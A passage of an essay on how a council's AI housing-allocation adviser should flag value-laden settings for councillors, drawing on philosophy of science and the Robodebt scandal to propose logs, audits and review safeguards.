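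Whoever sets the criteria and the cut-off for flagging controls part of the council's agenda. That could be the majority party, the housing manager who writes the AI's instructions, or a developer whose default settings nobody changes. There is no neutral way to set them, because whether a parameter is political is itself a political question. *'Managing values' in health economics modelling* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2024) similarly argues that saying a health modelling decision has no ethical significance is an ethical judgement. It seems to follow that the council should flag its flagging rule, then flag the rule it used to do that, and so on without end.

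### Whether the regress stops

The council doesn't have to settle every higher level of the regress before it can allocate a home, because it needs a selection rule only when a list is too long to read. The formula has 300 settings, while the flagging rule might have a dozen, such as which groups to compare, how wide a range to test and how many flags to raise. Councillors can discuss all 12 in one meeting, so nobody has to select among them, and the regress ends there.

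If the council approves the rule only in general terms, whoever interprets it still decides some of what gets flagged. A councillor can vote for "flag anything that significantly affects a vulnerable group" without knowing whether this covers the treatment of part-years. Whoever interprets "significantly" then makes the decision she thought she was making. Before the vote, the AI could apply the proposed rule to the council's existing scheme and list what it would have flagged and left out. It would also help if the council voted before the AI drafts the new formula, when it is harder to tell whom a given cut-off will favour.

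A majority could still approve a rule that hides the questions it would rather not debate. Requiring two thirds of councillors to agree would make this harder, but it would also let a minority keep a bad rule in place. Councils already function despite having the same problem with all their procedures.

### Mapping the options for politicians

Once the council has a rule, it still has to decide how much judgement to leave to its advisers, human or artificial. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, start from three models described by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the technocratic model, experts choose both the aims of a policy and the means. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the aims and experts find the means. In the pragmatic model, experts, politicians and the public discuss both. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the first two models wrongly assume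 that experts can recommend means without making value judgements. They also think accounts of the third often don't explain what experts should contribute.

In the "pragmatic-enlightened model", experts work with stakeholders to map several policy paths and their consequences, and politicians choose between them. Seeing the consequences can lead politicians to change their goals as well as how they pursue them. A government that learns how much a climate target depends on bioenergy, and how that would affect food supplies, may reconsider the target. Similarly, councillors who see how many fewer homes go to disabled applicants when waiting time earns points may decide to rewrite the instruction they gave the AI.

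The best argument for this model is that people who disagree can use the same assessment. Edenhofer and Kowarsch warn that if an assessment takes sides on a disputed value, politicians on the other side are likely to reject all of it, including the facts. If a housing analysis assumed that waiting should count for little, half the council would probably reject it from the start.

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown reply that experts can't draw such a map without making value judgements of their own. *On Elephants and Octopuses* (Bschir and Lohse, 2025) quotes their conclusion that science involves "a complex series of judgments whose complete deferral is unattainable". Many of these judgements are also so technical that Havstad and Brown think experts should keep them. The council's AI would still have to make value judgements after choosing its flags. Ten flags with three options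 each allow 59,049 formulas, and the AI might present four of them in detail. To choose those four, it has to decide which differences are worth a councillor's time. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis on the UN's climate panel, also concludes that the model fails because of complexity and the values in each decision, though it suggests that involving stakeholders could fix some of the problems.

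Havstad and Brown are right about complete deferral, but the council can benefit from deferral that is far from complete. A slightly slanted map still gives councillors choices they would not otherwise have had. Havstad and Brown's objection does mean that the AI should explain how it picked the four formulas, and that nobody should call the map neutral. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad argue that a public institution like science has to trade authority against autonomy. On that view, the more a council relies on a developer's AI to draw its maps, the less freedom the developer should have to set the flagging rule in private.

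Advisers can also leave too many decisions to others. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, the philosopher Mathias Frisch criticises the "hedging defence", the idea that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging what they say. He thinks it breaks a "no-passing-the-buck principle", under which scientists should give their scientific judgement when they can and when public debate needs it. An AI would pass the buck if its evidence pointed to a need for 280 ground-floor flats and it asked councillors to choose a number between 200 and 300. A developer worried about blame has a reason to build such an AI, because if the city ran short of flats, the developer could say that the councillors had picked the number. Frisch's principle covers only scientific judgement, so it doesn't require the AI to recommend a weight for waiting time.

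### Using values the public already holds

The AI also needs values to guide the settings it doesn't flag. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists should use values held by the public or its representatives. As Harvard and Winsberg explain, he wants this at least for headline results, and scientists can test other values alongside. If most people would rather overestimate future wildfires than underestimate them, the main forecast would assume severe fires. Research teams would then make the same key assumptions, so people couldn't endorse whichever study assumed what they liked. Citizens would also have less need to check each study for hidden values.

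Applying the council's published policies could save it a lot of time. If its housing strategy already answers six of ten political choices, the AI can apply those answers, report each in a line, and use their six places on the list of flagged choices for something else.

The philosopher Soazig Le Bihan, whose criticisms Harvard and Winsberg summarise, argues that a polarised public has no shared values to use, and that a marginalised group may have good reason to distrust the values that most people share. Schroeder would remove racist and sexist values, along with those based on false beliefs, and give extra weight to the values of groups that suffer discrimination. Le Bihan answers that deciding what to remove takes a moral judgement, and that it is unclear why the majority would accept the extra weight. In the housing case, 80% of residents might agree that newcomers should live in the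 city for ten years before applying. Most of the people this would hurt haven't arrived yet, so a survey of residents would leave them out.

Lusk (2020), in *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View*, asks what would make it legitimate to use the public's values. Consultations often attract people with a special interest in the subject, so an expert who adopts their values may only replace one unelected group's preferences with another's. Lusk borrows an answer from deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions become legitimate through open discussion in which people have equal standing, give each other reasons and face no threats.

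Lusk applies this to Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. If a representative body has decided that research should plan for the worst drought, modellers should do so whatever their client wants. But while people are still debating the region's priorities, each group may bring forecasts based on its own values, provided it discloses them. He thinks that using only officially endorsed values could be harmful. If everyone plans with optimistic rainfall forecasts, the risk of a shortage may not come up until an environmental group commissions a pessimistic one.

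This suggests that once councillors have voted on a question, the council's AI should apply their answer. Until then, a tenants' federation or an opposition party should be able to ask for the formula to be run with its own preferred settings. The council would have to do this itself because it can't hand out applicants' records, but each run takes very little time.

### Advisers with different values

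A council could also stop looking for the right values and hire advisers who disagree. Bschir and Lohse discuss such a proposal by the philosopher Stephen John. In 2021, the committee that advises the British government on vaccines recommended against vaccinating adolescents for COVID-19. It considered the direct health benefits to them but left out other effects, such as less time in isolation and less spread of the virus. Ministers didn't follow the advice, and John thinks they were justified because they could reasonably weigh the values differently.

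John would have several separate panels each make a recommendation based on its own mix of facts and values, and let politicians choose between them. That way, no panel has to identify its own hidden value judgements, which John thinks are often too deeply built into a discipline's methods to separate out. A flagging system depends on somebody finding those judgements, whereas separate panels would reveal a disagreement even if nobody could say where it came from.

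Bschir and Lohse prefer to put the experts on one panel, where they can challenge each other's assumptions. The panel would then offer politicians at least two options with different priorities. This should reveal more hidden values, and politicians would not receive a set of conflicting reports from which they could pick whatever suited them. Bschir and Lohse concede that a panel takes more resources.

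If three advisers each flag ten settings, the council could receive 30, far more than it can examine in an afternoon. But if one person merges the lists, that person sets the agenda. One compromise would be a list of ten settings, in which each adviser picks three that nobody can veto and the tenth is the remaining setting that most of them flagged. The advisers could then disagree about what is political without anyone having to settle the question first. The council would still have to decide whose values deserve an adviser, but it could let each political party appoint one. If the advisers are AIs, they should be different models.

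Harvard and Winsberg would rather involve stakeholders in the modelling itself. Their example is LEAP, a Canadian model that will help estimate whether air filters are a cost-effective way to prevent and manage asthma. Models like this can involve hundreds or thousands of decisions, so patients and the public can't take part in all of them. Harvard and Winsberg suggest that each team decide at the start which decisions everyone will make together, which will follow guidelines or another outside source, and which the modellers will make alone and disclose. To help sort them, they call a decision "pivotal" if the best choice is uncertain, if it greatly affects the results, or if team members would probably disagree about it. How to represent future wildfires is one such decision. Other decisions are "opaque", meaning that modellers find them hard to explain to outsiders and should at least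 admit this.

The most political decision may be the choice of what to study, which comes before any flagging. A person who wants to tackle the causes of climate change might object to studying air filters at all, and would find it hard to reopen that question after joining the team. The council should therefore consult applicants before it writes the AI's instructions. Stakeholders are also hard to define, since anyone may develop asthma and every taxpayer helps pay for treatment.

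### How a correct warning disappeared in Australia

All these proposals assume that a flag reaches the person it is meant for. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, officials raised the right warning, but cabinet never saw it.

The scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers often reported income only for a longer period. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the income evenly over that period. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. If her employer reported only the yearly total, the system would average her income to $500 a fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

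Income averaging was in effect a rule for missing data, a kind of setting few people would think to flag. Officials had previously used it only in limited circumstances, and they reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. The new scheme was to include 866,857 reviews. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. Averaging was therefore likely to change from a fallback for unusual cases into the normal method.

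In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, passed the warning to ministers in a brief in February 2015. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the brief as saying that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the draft proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

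The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the fullest account of those 11 days. The commission found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services, the department that had raised the warning, by saying that a revised proposal would not use averaging. It concluded that the most likely explanation was that a demanding superior had worn him down. Senior officials also generally understood that a proposal was less likely to go ahead if it needed legislation, because the Senate might reject it. The commission said there was too little admissible evidence to refer the official for prosecution.

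The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that Morrison had asked officials to avoid legislation and concluded that he had not acted corruptly. The royal commissioner had criticised him for not properly asking why the department had changed its mind, as Region reports.

The two inquiries also differ on what the officials believed. The royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the scheme no longer needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it reasonably possible that the official had come to believe this. His colleagues argued that averaging had always been a last resort, so using it on people who didn't reply changed nothing. So a flag can disappear because somebody lies or because people convince themselves that it no longer applies.

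There was a second chance to act on the warning in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that another official, this time from Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation. The Ombudsman's own staff doubted the department's legal advice, but the official in charge "chose not to comment on legality", according to The Canberra Times. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's chief legal adviser found that aspects of averaging broke the law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

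The warning about Robodebt concerned the law, so lawyers backed it and a court could eventually decide whether it was right. A warning that a housing formula favours time spent waiting over disability would be easier to drop, because it has no lawyers behind it and no right answer for a court to give. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany every version sent to other agencies or cabinet ministers. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

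The council could do something similar by having the AI send its flags to the housing manager and every councillor at the same time. The manager could add comments, but he couldn't delete a flag without recording his name and a reason. But a manager who tells the AI not to trouble councillors with detail may stop it from raising a flag in the first place, so the council also needs to check what the AI left out.

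### Four safeguards and their costs

A public log of unflagged parameters is the safeguard that adds the least work, because the AI should be keeping one anyway. The other safeguards depend on it. Most of the work falls to the log's readers. Schroeder doubts that many people have the time and skill to trace a value judgement through complex research, and a log of 285 dull entries would put off most residents. An official who wanted to hide a setting could describe it vaguely and place it among the date formats.

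Some entries also have to stay secret. If a benefits agency publishes the suspicion score at which it stops payments, fraudsters will try to stay below it. But secrecy can easily extend too far. The Point (2025) reports research finding that Robodebt was hard to investigate partly because an exemption for cabinet documents covered so many of the relevant papers. The government accepted 56 of the royal commission's recommendations in some form, according to The Canberra Times, but refused to give up that exemption. The council's log should at least show that a withheld entry exists, who withheld it and why, and an outside auditor should be able to read the entry itself.

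The auditor would also check a random sample of the log for political choices that the AI failed to flag. If five of the 285 unflagged settings are political, an auditor who checks 30 has a 43% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes per setting, the check takes ten hours. Finding a miss is much more likely if councils using the same AI share the work. If ten councils have five misses each and check 30 settings each, the chance that at least one of them finds a miss is more than 99%. A miss found in one council is a good reason to look for it in the others.

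Councils should pay for the audit, because an auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor should choose the sample only after the log is final, so that nobody can revise the sampled entries in advance. The auditor also needs direct access to the code, because the Robodebt investigation shows the risk of relying on explanations from the people under investigation.

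Opposition parties and affected groups could have a right to demand a flag. This would catch choices that the AI and the majority both miss or would both rather not raise, but it would take up councillors' time. If the opposition and eight local groups demanded two flags each, the 18 flags would take six hours, longer than the whole afternoon. A party could also delay the scheme just by using this right. The council could reserve three places for these demands, draw lots if there are more, and postpone the rest to the next meeting.

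Letting the majority decide which groups count as affected would be risky. A group could instead qualify if its members do worse under the draft than under a defensible alternative, which the AI can test by rerunning the formula. The council might also fund a housing charity to make demands on behalf of people sleeping on the street.

The last safeguard is a yearly review of misses. Reviewers would go through complaints, appeals and rule changes, and ask whether each one involved a setting the AI should have flagged. A council could do this with a few weeks of staff time. Waiting for a scandal can create far more work. The royal commission on Robodebt received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The people who set the cut-off shouldn't run the review, since they would be tempted to dismiss every miss as a technicality. Their opponents might be just as tempted to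 count any unpopular result as a miss, so reviewers should ask what the AI could have known when it wrote the formula.

Even an honest review will tend to increase the number of flags, because a missed political choice angers applicants and may make the news, while nobody complains about the 20 minutes wasted on an unnecessary flag. If each review adds three flags and removes none, a council that started with ten will have 25 after five years, and its members will be skimming them again. Reviewers should therefore have to remove a flag for every one they add, unless the councillors agree to meet for longer.
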